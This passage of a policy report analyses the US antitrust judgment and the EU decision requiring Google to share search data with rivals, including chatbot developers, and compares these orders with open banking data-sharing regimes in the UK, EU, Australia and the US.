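- show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising
- pose no risk to national security.

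There is no minimum number of users and no financial test, so a start-up that the European rules would exclude could qualify.

The plaintiffs decide on applications after consulting the expert committee. Google had wanted the court to decide on security, national security and an applicant's plans. Commentators criticised the European scheme for letting Google vet its own competitors, and leaving these decisions to the government prevents that. It also gives the government considerable discretion, since the judgment does not define a national security risk or a sufficient plan.

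Companies must reapply for approval every year. The plaintiffs called this red tape, but Google argued that a company could win approval, abandon its plans and keep the data. In the opinion it published with the judgment, the US District Court for the District of Columbia sided with Google because an audit might discover such abuse only after it had happened. The court expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble with renewal.

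Recipients must sign a licence that lets them use the data only to serve users through a search engine, search text ads or an AI product. The judge made clear that they may use the data to improve their algorithms. Recipients may not sell or share the data without permission from the committee or the court. Google wanted to limit use to customers in the United States, but the judge dropped this condition because many search engines use one system worldwide.

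### The Technical Committee

The Technical Committee has five members, with expertise in fields such as search technology, economics and data privacy. The US government, the Colorado group of states and Google each choose one member, and these three choose the other two. Unless the court makes an exception, members may not work for Google or a competitor from six months before their appointment until a year after their term ends. Google pays for the committee, which can question Google's staff, inspect its systems and examine its source code.

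The committee advises the plaintiffs on how to protect the people whose data is shared, and the plaintiffs decide. Google then has up to six months to put the safeguards in place. It can ask the court to overrule any recommendation.

The judgment has no equivalent of the European threshold of 50 users for each name or word. It also does not define anonymisation or set a date for deleting the data. Leaving these points open gives the experts time to find a good method and learn from the European tests. But the judge ordered sharing before anyone knew how much useful data would remain after anonymisation or how many people a recipient could identify.

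DuckDuckGo, which stands to receive the data, has suggested a method for anonymizing it. Jerome (2026), in *Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility*, reports that three filtering steps remove 7.25 percent of the company's English searches and would remove about 2 percent at Google's volume. The rate is probably lower for Google because more people type each rare query there. Google's first European dataset, by comparison, left out 30 to 40 percent of searches. DuckDuckGo's filters caught every problematic query in a sample that the company checked by hand. That check could find queries that look revealing, but it could not show whether someone with other data could identify the person behind an ordinary-looking one.

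The proposal also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Tech Policy Press' *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* argues that re-identification should cost far more than it is worth, and that the chance of re-identifying any one person should be low enough to discourage reasonable attempts. That standard works better against a company that mines data for profit than against a curious employee.

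### A remedy to fit the wrong

American courts can take away the "fruits" of an antitrust violation. The judge counted Google's user data as a fruit because its illegal contracts had brought it searches that rivals might otherwise have received. Google objected that he should first measure how much of its data came from those contracts, since it already dominated search when they began. He replied that no precedent required such precision, and that once the government has proved a violation, courts should resolve doubts about the remedy in its favour.

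Judge Amit Mehta required stronger evidence for harsher remedies. Before making Google sell Chrome, he wanted clearer evidence that its illegal contracts had caused its dominance. He did not find it, because Google had also built the best search engine and Microsoft had missed the shift to mobile phones. For data sharing, he required only that it be a reasonable way to undo the harm.

Judge Mehta decided which data Google must share mostly by asking whether the data came from its violation. He included click records because they come from searches, and excluded the Knowledge Graph because it mostly does not. But the origin of data is a poor guide to how much they would help a rival. A spam score or a click log can be a product of the violation and still fail to bring users to another search engine.

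The judge also considered whether sharing would discourage innovation. Kevin Murphy, Google's economic expert, said Google would invest less if it could not keep the returns from its improvements. The plaintiffs' expert, Tasneem Chipty, replied that better rivals would force Google to keep improving. She conceded that rivals might free-ride, but expected them to invest anyway to set their products apart.

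The judge found the risk to Google's incentive to invest smaller than Google suggested, partly because search advertising is the core of its revenue and partly because competition in AI would force it to keep spending on search. Limiting the number of releases reduces the risk further, since rivals would not see the effects of an improvement until the next release. But fewer releases also make the data less valuable to rivals, so the judge gave up some of the remedy's benefit to protect that incentive.

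### Too weak or too strong?

Both sides have appealed, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026). At trial, the government argued for a stronger remedy on the grounds that Google's defaults would remain powerful even after its contracts stopped being exclusive. Google can still pay to be the default, but each agreement must end within a year, and payment for one device or search box cannot depend on another. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies therefore leave the conduct at the centre of the case largely unchanged.

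The judge accepted much of this criticism. He wrote that continued payments could blunt the other remedies, and that he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover. But he feared that a ban would hurt phone makers and small browser developers that depend on the money. He also feared that most of them would keep Google as the default anyway, so Google would keep the users and save tens of billions of dollars. An Apple executive had testified that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers.

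In Allcott and colleagues' model, getting people to try Bing changed its market share far more than giving it Google's data did, which supports the critics on one point. But a permanent Bing default left users worse off, and the model provides little evidence about small search engines or chatbots.

Google argues that it did not break the law, because it won its default positions through competition on the merits. MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that Google also calls the remedies "contrary to law". If the appeals court accepts the first argument, the data-sharing requirement will lose its legal basis, however useful the data might be to rivals.

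Google (2025) also objected on privacy grounds, its other main objection, warning in a brief before the final judgment that letting recipients sell or pass on the data would violate users' privacy and security. The judge largely agreed. He wrote that user data would probably still contain highly sensitive information after anonymisation, and the plaintiffs' lawyer could not name a case in which resale would be appropriate. The licence deals with the objection to resale, but the data could still be stolen or misused by staff.

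The size of that risk depends on the safeguards. Outsiders could at least examine the European scheme's rules and argue over its tests, while the American method was still undecided when Google asked the court to stop the sharing.

### The delay and the appeal

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the data-sharing and syndication orders, but not the limits on its contracts, until the appeal was over. In court papers quoted by PYMNTS, it offered to make all other preparations during the appeal if it did not yet have to hand over data or supply rivals with search results and ads. According to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*, Google argued that disclosure would be irreversible and that users have an interest in what happens to their searches.

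The government opposed Google's request for a suspension "only for now", because sharing was still months away. The judge refused the request on 7 May 2026 for the same reason, writing that nobody yet had "any concrete point of reference for the harms" (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). He did not decide whether sharing would cause irreparable harm. Google can ask again once a competitor is set to receive access (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026).

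In May, Google had shared no data and no company was ready to receive any. The safeguards were the main obstacle. Jerome describes a six-month effort by the committee to recommend them. If that period began in February, when the judgment took effect, the recommendations would have been due around August 2026, and Google could then have taken until about February 2027 to build the system. The two sides were still disputing how to carry out the order in October 2026, so even that date looks optimistic.

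Committee members may not speak publicly about their work, and their reports to the plaintiffs are confidential. This protects Google's trade secrets and users' data, but it keeps independent researchers from checking the anonymisation unless the plaintiffs or the court publish the method.

Delay also shortens the time rivals have to receive user data. Google's duty to share the data ends with the judgment in early 2032 unless the court extends it, whether the first release comes in 2027 or 2029. For syndication, by contrast, the judge gave each recipient five full years from the day it signs a licence, after DuckDuckGo warned that Google could use up the time by prolonging negotiations.

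Both sides asked the appeals court to hear argument as early as 9 December 2026. The court could overturn the 2024 ruling, change the remedy or send parts of it back to the judge. The timing matters because the judgment does not require recipients to delete the data if Google wins. The licence could require deletion, but a rival would still know which addresses it had found in the index and might already have trained a ranking system on the clicks.

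### The American and European terms

Unlike the European order, the American order gives rivals part of Google's index and a supply of its search results, but the European order gives them much fresher and more detailed data on what users do.

| | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the duty | Remedy for an antitrust violation | Standing rule for dominant platforms |
| Who approves recipients | US government and states, advised by the committee | Google, under the Commission's criteria, with independent audits |
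| Minimum size | None, but a plan to compete | 50,000 monthly EU users |
| User data | Data behind Glue and RankEmbed, at least twice in six years | One record per search, daily, at least seven days old |
| Index data | One snapshot of addresses, dates and spam scores | None beyond the results shown to users |
| Advertising data | Refused | Type, position and clicks, without addresses |
| Price of data | Marginal cost | Extra costs plus a capped return |
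| Anonymisation | Plaintiffs decide, advised by the committee | Detailed rules in the decision |
| Google's search results | Five-year licence with a falling limit | Not included |
| Length of access to user data | Until the judgment ends in early 2032 | Up to five years per recipient |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Under appeal, with the rules for sharing in dispute | Under challenge, with sharing due in January 2027 |

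## What the orders give AI developers and what they withhold

EU lawmakers wrote Article 6(11) before ChatGPT existed, and the American case against Google is older still. Google argued in both places that AI developers had no claim to its search data, and lost. Chatbot developers can now apply for records that would help their products find web pages. In Europe they may not train general-purpose models on those records, while the American rules on training are vaguer.

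### Is a chatbot a search engine?

Under the Digital Markets Act, only companies that run a search engine can ask for Google's data. Google told the Commission that chatbots are not search engines, even if they can search the web. It called them virtual assistants, which the act treats as a separate kind of service, and argued that people use them for different purposes. It also claimed that they cannot handle navigational queries, in which someone types a website's name to reach it. In April 2026, according to PPC Land, Google sent the Commission a further paper arguing that Article 6(11) does not require it to support grounding.

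The act takes its definition of a search engine from a 2019 EU regulation. The service must let users enter queries on any subject to search, in principle, all websites, and it may return results in any format. The Commission interprets "any subject" as the topic of a query, so a chatbot can qualify without serving every purpose for which people use Google. It adds that chatbots handle navigational queries, since they supply links and a user can tell one to return a site's main address whenever they type only its name.

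The Commission's better argument is that the part of a chatbot that looks things up crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks pages like any other search engine, whatever the language model does with them afterwards. One company, unnamed in the decision, is building an engine to answer about 80 percent of its traffic from its own index and would buy results for the rest.

According to a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the April draft, chatbots may not automatically fit the definition, because many do not let users enter queries to search all websites. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter, for example, is not searching. The July decision addresses this by applying the definition to the search component, so a company qualifies even if its search engine is part of a broader service. This is convincing for a chatbot with its own index but less so for one that only forwards queries to Bing, although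 many traditional search engines do the same. The definition may also have to move to another law, since in April 2026 the EU was considering a proposal to repeal the 2019 regulation that contains it.

In the American case, the parties disputed how far a remedy can reach beyond the original wrong. Google argued that AI products were outside the markets it had monopolised and had played no part in the case against it. On this view, contracts that kept rival search engines off phones in the 2010s could not have harmed chatbots, because chatbots did not yet exist.

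Judge Mehta replied that a remedy can also prevent the same conduct from spreading to a new product. Chatbots that search the web do a similar job to search engines, and Google could use its dominance in search to gain an advantage over them. He relied on the antitrust case against Microsoft, in which the courts let the remedy cover newer technologies that could play the same role as the software Microsoft had tried to suppress. This reasoning fits the ban on exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app well, because such contracts would repeat the illegal conduct. It fits data sharing less well, because the judge ordered that to take away something Google had already gained. Giving the data to chatbot developers makes sense only if they will compete with Google Search, which is why he requires recipients to plan to do so.

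Google attacks this weaker point in its appeal brief of May 2026. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes Google's complaint that the judge "never found what effect (if any) Google's conduct had on the market". If the appeals court requires such a finding, access for AI companies will be especially hard to defend, because nobody can count the users a chatbot lost before it launched.

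The two sides also disagreed about which AI products should count. The plaintiffs' definition covered anything that uses generative AI, which would have included features in Gmail and Google Photos. Google objected that this went far beyond what the plaintiffs had previously sought, and proposed a short list of product types instead. The judge chose a definition between the two, under which a product counts if one of its principal functions is to answer requests for information on a wide variety of topics. This includes ChatGPT but not a tool that only generates images.

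### What AI developers said they needed

OpenAI's testimony suggests that it wanted live search results most urgently. It had problems with its existing search provider, so in July 2024 it asked for access to Google's search interface. Google refused in August, saying it would involve too many competitors, according to an email described in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome, exec testifies at trial* (2025). NPR (2025) reported that OpenAI had also tried to build its own index and found it too expensive and time-consuming.

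OpenAI kept working on its index. Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, testified that Google's index and query data would ease that work and speed up development (Law360, *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI*, 2025). He said ChatGPT was still years from answering 80 percent of queries with its own search technology, according to Business Standard. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this testimony, but it made its request to Google before the remedies trial, which supports the claim that it lacked good search results.

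Tech Policy Press' *Analyzing Week One of Google Search's Antitrust Remedies Trial* describes two other obstacles that Turley named. Google did not let rival assistants work as smoothly in its Chrome browser as its own assistant, and its agreements with publishers kept rivals from getting better terms than Google's. Perplexity, whose chatbot answers questions with links to its sources, cared most about phones. Its chief business officer said some phone carriers could not install its app because of their obligations to Google.

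The American judgment gives developers much of what they asked for. A chatbot company can buy Google's live results and rearrange them, because the judge refused to let Google impose its usual conditions, such as requiring buyers to keep the results in order or add a "Powered by Google" label. OpenAI had said it did not want to recreate a page of ten links.

AI developers could lose much of this benefit because Google has to supply results only for queries from human users in the United States, and "synthetic" queries do not qualify. A chatbot usually writes the search query itself, and may write several to answer one question. The judgment does not define "synthetic", so Google could argue that a chatbot's queries do not qualify. But the judge's discussion of how OpenAI would repackage results suggests that he meant to include them.

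The European search decision provides no live results. According to the European Commission, a companion decision on phones will let Android users start a rival assistant by voice from July 2027 and have it carry out tasks in their apps, such as booking a taxi. In the United States, Google may no longer require companies that license its app store to carry Gemini or leave out rival AI products. The judge also rejected Google's request to keep the right to tie Gemini to Google Maps and YouTube. He did not change Google's agreements with publishers.

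### The ban on training general-purpose models

European recipients may use the data only to improve search. The European Commission's examples include understanding queries, suggesting spellings, ranking and retrieving pages, grounding a chatbot's answers and deciding which sites to index. Recipients may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models, build consumer profiles or target advertising. A footnote in the decision specifies that the training ban covers the language model underneath a chatbot.

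The distinction would be simple if a chatbot's search system consisted of tables and formulas. Modern retrieval systems are often trained models, and some developers make them by adapting a general language model. Consider four ways in which a company could use the records of people who searched for the grand prix attack:

- It trains a small model to predict which pages people will find useful. This is a ranking system, so the rules allow it.
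- It takes a copy of its chatbot's language model and trains the copy only to turn users' questions into good search queries. This seems allowed, since the copy is part of the search system.
- It trains the chatbot's main model on the queries and clicks, so that the model answers chess questions better from memory. The rules forbid this.
- It uses the ranking model to pick the best web pages, then trains the main model on those pages. The main model never sees a Google record, but it benefits from what Google's users clicked.

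The last case is the most difficult, and the Commission's guidance does not address it. The published rules on testing add to the uncertainty, because they require recipients to check any "ranking, retrieval or chatbot models" they train on the data. That wording implies a company may train some chatbot models on it, presumably to search better.

Auditors can detect the simplest breaches. A company must log every access to the separate environment that holds the data and document each model it trains on them, so training the main model directly on the records would leave traces. But the company has to move a ranking model out of that environment to serve users, and auditors examine only the data, whatever the company derives from them inside the environment, and the staff and subcontractors who handle them. If the separation holds, auditors must exclude teams without access to the data. A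 team that later uses the ranking model to select training text for the chatbot could therefore fall outside the audit.

The test before release would not catch this either, because it checks whether a model reproduces records that could identify somebody, not what the company uses the model for. The loophole may matter little in practice, because the training experiments suggest that user records add almost nothing to a model's general knowledge, mathematics or coding, and a developer that exploited the loophole would risk losing the data.

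The American judgment does not expressly ban training general-purpose models. The US District Court for the District of Columbia explained that recipients may use the licence to improve their algorithms and products, as long as the final purpose is a competitive product in the markets at issue. OpenAI could argue that training its main model on the records improves ChatGPT, which is an eligible product. Google could reply that a general-purpose model also writes code and letters, tasks unrelated to search. The plaintiffs and the Technical Committee could settle the question in the licence template they have to write.

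The judge was clearer about the live results that Google sells, agreeing with Google in a footnote that rivals should not use them to train language models. This makes sense because the results come with text from web pages, which is more useful for training a general model than a list of clicks.

### Who is likely to gain?

Large chatbot companies can meet the European conditions easily. ChatGPT had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than 3,000 times the minimum. A search engine just above the minimum must follow the same security rules. It has to encrypt the data, use logins that resist phishing, keep copies off employees' computers and train authorised staff every year. It must also pay for audits that give "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence that requires the auditor to test the controls in operation.

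Auditors must take existing security certificates into account, which helps companies that already have them. Price is the only term that favours smaller companies, since Google may charge very large ones an extra margin.

Earlier measures under the Digital Markets Act also helped established companies more than new ones. An analysis cited by PPC Land found they had done more for Bing and Mozilla's Firefox than for European challengers. Firefox gained 6 million EU users, while Google kept about 90 percent of the search market. The comparison is loose, because a measure such as a choice screen affects what people pick, whereas shared data affects how good a search engine can become. But it shows that a company with a known product and enough staff can respond to new rules sooner than a newcomer.

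Small European engines may still improve more than ChatGPT or Bing, because they see so few rare queries. In August 2025, the German search engine Ecosia began serving French users from a European index it built with the French engine Qwant. The partners could use Google's records in this index, but they still need engineers who can train ranking systems on billions of records. Better results would also have to attract users, and the Bing experiments suggest that this happens slowly.

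The commentary in Wolters Kluwer warns that sharing data with chatbot developers could widen their lead over small search engines, and that the policy could replace Google with another dominant company instead of producing several smaller competitors. It estimates that AI services handled about 4.3 percent of the search market in early 2026 and could exceed 10 percent by the end of 2027. The warning is plausible, because chatbot developers get the same data as small search engines and have far more money to spend on using it. But excluding chatbots would leave Google's own chatbots with an advantage in retrieval over the competitors most likely to take users from Google.

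The American order sets no minimum size, so a small start-up could qualify, but the data may help it less than a larger company. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that the judge's narrower version of the plaintiffs' plan may not work for either the index or the user data. If so, the American order would most help companies that mainly need live results. That description fits OpenAI in 2025 better than Microsoft, which already has its own search engine.

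### Other ways to get the same ability

Shared records are one of several ways to help a chatbot find and use web pages.

| Route | What a developer gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling the web | Text of pages for its own index | Expensive, and some sites block new crawlers |
| Scraping Google | Google's ranked results | Legal risk, no record of clicks |
| Syndication | Live ranked results | The supplier can raise the price or stop |
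| Copying a stronger model's answers | Some of that model's general skills | No current web pages |
| Shared search data | What people searched for and clicked | Needs an index and a ranking system |

AI companies have invested millions of dollars in their own indexes, according to Fortune's *The Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one big reason* (2025). They may not need one as large as Google's. Tech Policy Press' *US Court's Remedies Not Enough* notes that Bing's is about a fifth of the size, and suggests that grounding may require only a targeted set of good websites. This has some support from testimony reproduced by the US Department of Justice, in which Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, confirmed that the Gemini app grounds its answers on a subset of Google's ranking through a system called FastSearch. But Google can choose a good subset because it has already ranked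 the whole web with the help of its users' clicks.

Crawling also depends on permission. Many large websites admit only a few crawlers, to save bandwidth. Nearly all of them admit Google's, because they need to appear in its results. A new developer therefore needs more than money to get the same pages.

Some developers have bought Google's results without Google's consent. SerpApi runs searches on Google and copies the results for its customers. Fortune reported that SerpApi listed Perplexity and Meta as customers in 2025 and had previously listed OpenAI and Apple. Google is suing SerpApi, and a developer that relies on scraped results could lose its supply if Google wins. Scraped results show which pages Google ranks highly, even for rare queries, so they reflect some of what Google has learned from clicks, but they do not show whether users were satisfied.

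Buying syndicated search results legally has become more expensive. Microsoft closed its Bing search interface for developers in August 2025, and the replacement costs between 40 and 483 percent more, according to PPC Land. Qwant had complained to the French competition authority about how Microsoft supplied search results, and the authority rejected the complaint that November. The American judgment gives developers another supplier, but it caps syndicated queries, so a chatbot company would have to answer most queries from its own index or through a different supplier.

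Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, weaker models improved mainly because they learned from better answers written by GPT-4o-mini. Such training transfers general skills, but a copied answer about the grand prix attack does not help a chatbot find a page published next week.

A company as rich as OpenAI can combine several of these routes, so losing access to Google's records would slow it down but not stop it. A small search engine can afford fewer alternatives, and the rising price of syndication makes the shared data more valuable to it.

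### Wider access, leaks and hostile states

People have more choice when more companies can offer good search. The Commission expects alternatives that protect privacy, support environmental causes or answer in conversation, and expects publishers to receive visitors from more sources. Wider access also makes it less likely that one company decides which sources a chatbot uses to answer questions about elections or medicine. These benefits require several good search systems to survive, so it matters whether small engines gain along with ChatGPT.

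Each additional recipient is also another place from which the data could leak. *Google Antitrust Ruling*, a commentary by the National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, says the US order leaves open important questions about consumer privacy. Google warned the Commission that the United States and other foreign governments could use intelligence laws to seize the data from recipients. The Commission responded by making checks on international transfers part of the eligibility assessment.

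To identify companies under the control of a dangerous state, the Commission uses four indicators:

- the state's laws require companies to report software flaws to it before anyone is known to have exploited them
- independent evidence shows that companies do this
- the country lacks effective courts and democratic oversight
- hackers under the state's control have carried out documented attacks.

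Google checks applicants against these indicators. It can also ask the Commission for an exemption if sharing with a particular company would threaten public security, and the Commission can grant one on its own initiative. In the American case, the government makes this judgement itself. The European test is easier for applicants to predict, while the American one can respond faster to secret intelligence but leaves more room for political favouritism.

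Both tests control who receives the records, but they do much less to control who benefits from them. Judge Mehta wrote that recipients may sell their own search results even if they used Google's data to produce them. A company that failed the security test could buy better results from one that passed. Excluding that company would still protect privacy, because it would not see anybody's searches, but would not keep the ability to search well from spreading.

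Faster diffusion could also intensify a race in which developers test powerful models less before release because more rivals are close behind. Search records probably contribute little to this, since they mainly improve retrieval and the European rules keep them out of general-purpose models. They could contribute indirectly by letting a developer spend less on search and more on its models, but the saving would be small for a company that already spends billions of dollars on computing.

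### Could the duty reach chatbots' own logs?

Gemini's logs are the most likely candidate for the next data Google has to share. The Commission already treats the Gemini app as a way into Google Search, and it left the terms for sharing the app's data to later talks because the app processes queries differently. The Commission could require sharing without designating another company or changing the law, although Google would probably contest the decision.

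OpenAI is further from such a duty. On 31 August 2026, the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. That law does not require OpenAI to give its logs to competitors. Article 6(11) would apply only if the Commission designated OpenAI as a gatekeeper for a search engine under the Digital Markets Act, which has its own tests of size and importance.

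The dispute over eligibility would make it easier to require AI developers to share their own data. The Commission has now treated ChatGPT as a search engine under one law and decided that chatbots with search functions can be search engines under the other. A developer that accepts this reasoning to obtain Google's data would find it awkward to reject it later if the Commission asked for the developer's data. Google's position is also awkward, because its argument that chatbots are not search engines would help protect ChatGPT's logs as well as Gemini's. The Commission was already considering how the law should treat such products, as its 2026 review of the act included a separate questionnaire on AI.

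The present rules would not suit chatbot logs. Article 6(11) covers rankings, queries, clicks and views, but the Wolters Kluwer commentary estimates that 82 percent of ChatGPT searches and 93 percent of Perplexity searches end without a click. Much of the useful information is instead in what users type next. The European rules for linking successive queries would separate a follow-up such as "I meant the chess opening" from the question it corrects, because the follow-up does not repeat the question.

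Chatbot messages also tend to be longer and more personal than searches. The limits on length and rare words would remove many of them, while looser limits would make people easier to identify. For AI Mode, the Commission avoided the problem by requiring Google to share only the first query in each session. The same rule for Gemini or ChatGPT would protect users, but it would leave out the users' replies that show whether an answer was good.

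The present US judgment is unlikely to make conversations with Gemini or ChatGPT available. It defines user data as data that Google obtains through a search engine, and the judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the data used to train Gemini. OpenAI was not a defendant, so requiring it to share ChatGPT's logs would take a new law or a successful case against it.

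## Open banking: what mandated access to payment data achieved

Governments required banks to share customers' records with competitors years before they required the same of Google, so economists have had time to measure some of the results. Under open banking, customers can have their bank send details of their payments to another company, such as a lender or a budgeting app. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) counted 49 countries that had adopted policies to promote open banking by October 2021. Almost all the regulators wanted more innovation, and 82 percent also wanted more competition.

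### How a customer shares an account

Someone with a current account at one bank and a credit card at another may want an app to show all their spending in one place. They pick the two banks in the app, which sends them to each bank's own login page. There they see which records the app is requesting and agree to share them. Each bank then gives the app a digital key that opens only those records, and the app never receives the password.

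The app then calls the bank's application programming interface (API), a set of standard commands that one company's computers use to request data from another's. One command might return the balance and another the past year's payments. The app can repeat the calls to keep its figures current. In most countries with open banking, a licensed company can also ask the bank to make a payment that the customer has authorised. If the customer withdraws consent, the key stops working, but the app may still hold records it fetched earlier.

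Where banks offer no such interface, apps often use screen scraping. The customer gives the app their password, and the app logs in as them and copies the web page. This is insecure and breaks easily, so an open banking rule can make customers safer even if it doesn't increase competition.

### Four regimes

In 2017 the UK's competition regulator ordered the country's nine largest banks to share data free of charge. TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026) dates the launch of open banking to 13 January 2018. Like the American judgment against Google, the order was a competition remedy, but it followed a market-wide investigation, not a finding that the banks had broken the law. The banks had to follow one technical standard and pay for an independent body, now called Open Banking Limited, to run it.

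The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) also required banks to share data, but regulators did not supply a technical standard. Australia created a broader Consumer Data Right, starting with banking. According to *Federated Learning for Open Banking* (2021), the scheme launched in July 2019, and customers could share savings and credit card data a year later.

In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not issue a rule implementing that right until October 2024. Banks sued, and a year later a court stopped enforcement of the rule while the bureau reconsidered it.

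| | UK | EU | Australia | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Competition order, then payment law | PSD2 | Consumer Data Right | Section 1033 |
| Technical standard | One, run by Open Banking Limited | None from regulators | One, set by a public body | Left to industry |
| Price to recipients | Free | Free | Free | In dispute |
| Position in 2026 | New framework promised by the end of the year | In force; lawmakers provisionally agreed on a replacement in November 2025 | In force | CFPB rewriting its rule as of August |

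### Investment in new companies

Babina and colleagues tested whether these policies brought in fintechs, companies that use new technology to offer financial services. They used venture capital deals from 2011 to 2021 in 21 countries with good records, and compared countries that had adopted open banking with others in the same region that had not yet adopted it. After adoption, the number of fintech deals rose by about 36 percent and the money invested more than doubled. For the median country, that meant seven more deals and $125 million more investment a year.

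Several checks support the view that open banking increased fintech investment. Before adoption, fintech investment was not rising faster in the adopting countries than elsewhere. After adoption, investment did not jump in other kinds of start-up or in cryptocurrency companies, which have little use for bank records.

However, the study covers at most eight separate policy changes, because three of the 21 countries never adopted a policy and more than half adopted the same EU directive, which the researchers treat as a single case. The investment also rose as soon as governments passed the policies, before most customers could share their data, so it reflects what investors expected and doesn't show whether customers benefited.

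### Loans to small companies

A separate British scheme gives better evidence about customers. From 2017, the nine largest banks had to share a business's current account, loan and credit card records with other lenders if the business agreed. The scheme covered only companies with annual sales below £25 million. Babina and colleagues compared companies on either side of that limit, with sales between £10 million and £40 million, from three years before the scheme began to three years after.

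The scheme made eligible companies 1.36 percentage points more likely to borrow from a new lender in a given year, an increase of about a quarter over the average rate of 5.3 percent. The effect appeared only among customers of the nine banks that had to share data, which makes other explanations much less likely. Most of the new lenders were not banks, and companies that borrowed from a new lender spent less on interest afterwards.

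In this comparison, open banking helped companies that already had a lender to find another. Companies that had never borrowed gained nothing measurable, although regulators often hope that open banking will help people and businesses with no credit history. The companies were fairly large, so the result may not hold for small businesses.

The evidence on individuals is weaker. In a UK survey of 4,310 people in February 2020, 8.6 percent of those who knew whether they used such services had a budgeting or savings app, and 5.5 percent had used open banking for credit. Those who had used it for credit were over 10 percent more likely to have a credit card or personal loan, but no more likely to have a student loan or use a pawnbroker, for which bank records hardly matter. Data sharing may have helped them get credit, but a simpler explanation is that people who want to borrow sign up for services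 that help them do so. The result did hold when the researchers controlled for the use of other credit.

### Uptake in the UK and Australia

Use of open banking in the UK has grown steadily. The service had 7 million active users in January 2023, five years after launch (FF News' *UK reaches 7 million Open Banking users milestone*). In June 2026 Open Banking Limited counted 18.81 million user connections, 40 million payments and 2.81 billion API calls.

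These figures overstate the number of people using open banking. Joachim explains in *Open banking in 2025* that connections are counted per bank brand, so somebody who links accounts at two banks counts twice. Open Banking Limited nevertheless described 15 million connections in 2025 as nearly one in three adults. The number of calls is an even weaker guide to demand. Calls average about 150 per connection per month, or five a day, and most probably come from apps refreshing automatically.

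Payments are a better sign that people find the service useful, and they grew by 57 percent in 2025. Many are ordinary purchases or tax bills. Others are "sweeping" payments, which move money automatically between a person's own accounts, for example into savings. The chair of Open Banking Limited has said that the British remedy "has worked", which is fair as a judgement about use. But the order was meant to make banks compete, and a customer who pays a tax bill through an app may still never switch banks.

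A legal duty and a common standard did not produce even that much use in Australia. A 2024 review by the consultancy Accenture for the Australian Banking Association found that only 0.31 percent of bank customers were actively sharing data at the end of 2023, although the industry had spent about A$1.5 billion on the system. The banks stood to benefit from a high cost estimate and a low uptake figure, but the way the figures were calculated is unlikely to explain the whole gap. One possible reason for the low uptake is that Australians could use the system to share records but not to make payments, the fastest-growing use in the UK.

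### When sharing hurts customers

Access to bank records helps lenders turn people away as well as accept them. Dan Kettle of the loan company Pheabs has said that repeated gambling in a customer's transactions might lead it to refuse a loan or charge more. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) shows that data sharing can leave every borrower worse off, including the reliable ones.

In their model, a bank and a fintech each run an imperfect test on a borrower before making an offer. A lender that wins a customer has to worry that its rival saw something bad and turned the customer down. This problem, known as the winner's curse, is worse for the lender with the poorer test, which therefore makes fewer offers. The other lender then faces less competition and can charge more.

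Before sharing, the bank is better at judging which borrowers will repay because it sees the customer's payments. Sharing gives the fintech the same records, which it can combine with its own data and perhaps better software. If this makes the fintech roughly as good as the bank at judging borrowers, competition increases and reliable borrowers pay less. If it makes the fintech much better, the bank competes less for borrowers, and the fintech can charge more than the bank used to.

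Borrowers could refuse to share their records, but lenders can take refusal as a sign of risk. Suppose that 1,000 people want a loan and 20 of them will repay nothing. A lender that cannot tell them apart and has no other costs breaks even at about 2 percent interest (20 ÷ 980). Now 800 reliable borrowers share their records and get a better offer elsewhere. The remaining 200 still include the 20 who will default, so the break-even rate rises to about 11 percent (20 ÷ 180). A reliable borrower who kept their records private pays this higher rate because the lender cannot tell them from those who will default.

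The penalty is smaller if many people refuse for reasons of privacy. If only 480 of the reliable borrowers share, the rate for everybody else is 4 percent (20 ÷ 500). Babina and colleagues built a different model to match British data and found that even people who declined were better off, because they gained more from the arrival of new lenders than they lost from the suspicion. They also found that nobody loses when companies use the records only to give better advice, since the companies aren't trying to screen out bad customers.

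The two models differ mainly in how many lenders enter. He, Huang and Zhou acknowledge that their result holds only if one fintech is much stronger than the rest, and that some borrowers gain if several fintechs are about equally good. The British survey cannot show which model is closer to the truth, because it does not record the interest rates people paid.

### Standards, fees and liability

A single standard lets an app developer write its software once and connect to every bank. Otherwise, it has to build and repair a separate connection for each bank or pay an intermediary to do so, which costs a small company relatively more. Someone also has to maintain the standard and notice when a bank's interface is slow or broken. Open Banking Limited publishes the banks' response times and the share of time their systems are working, which was 99.8 percent in June 2026 when weighted by use.

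This reasoning supports a common standard better than the data do. Babina and colleagues compared different kinds of policy and found tentative signs that forcing banks to share data was what mattered, but they had too few countries to say much about how such rules should be designed. *The future of smart data*, a study published by the UK government in January 2026, found both strengths and weaknesses in the British model and advised against copying it exactly in other industries.

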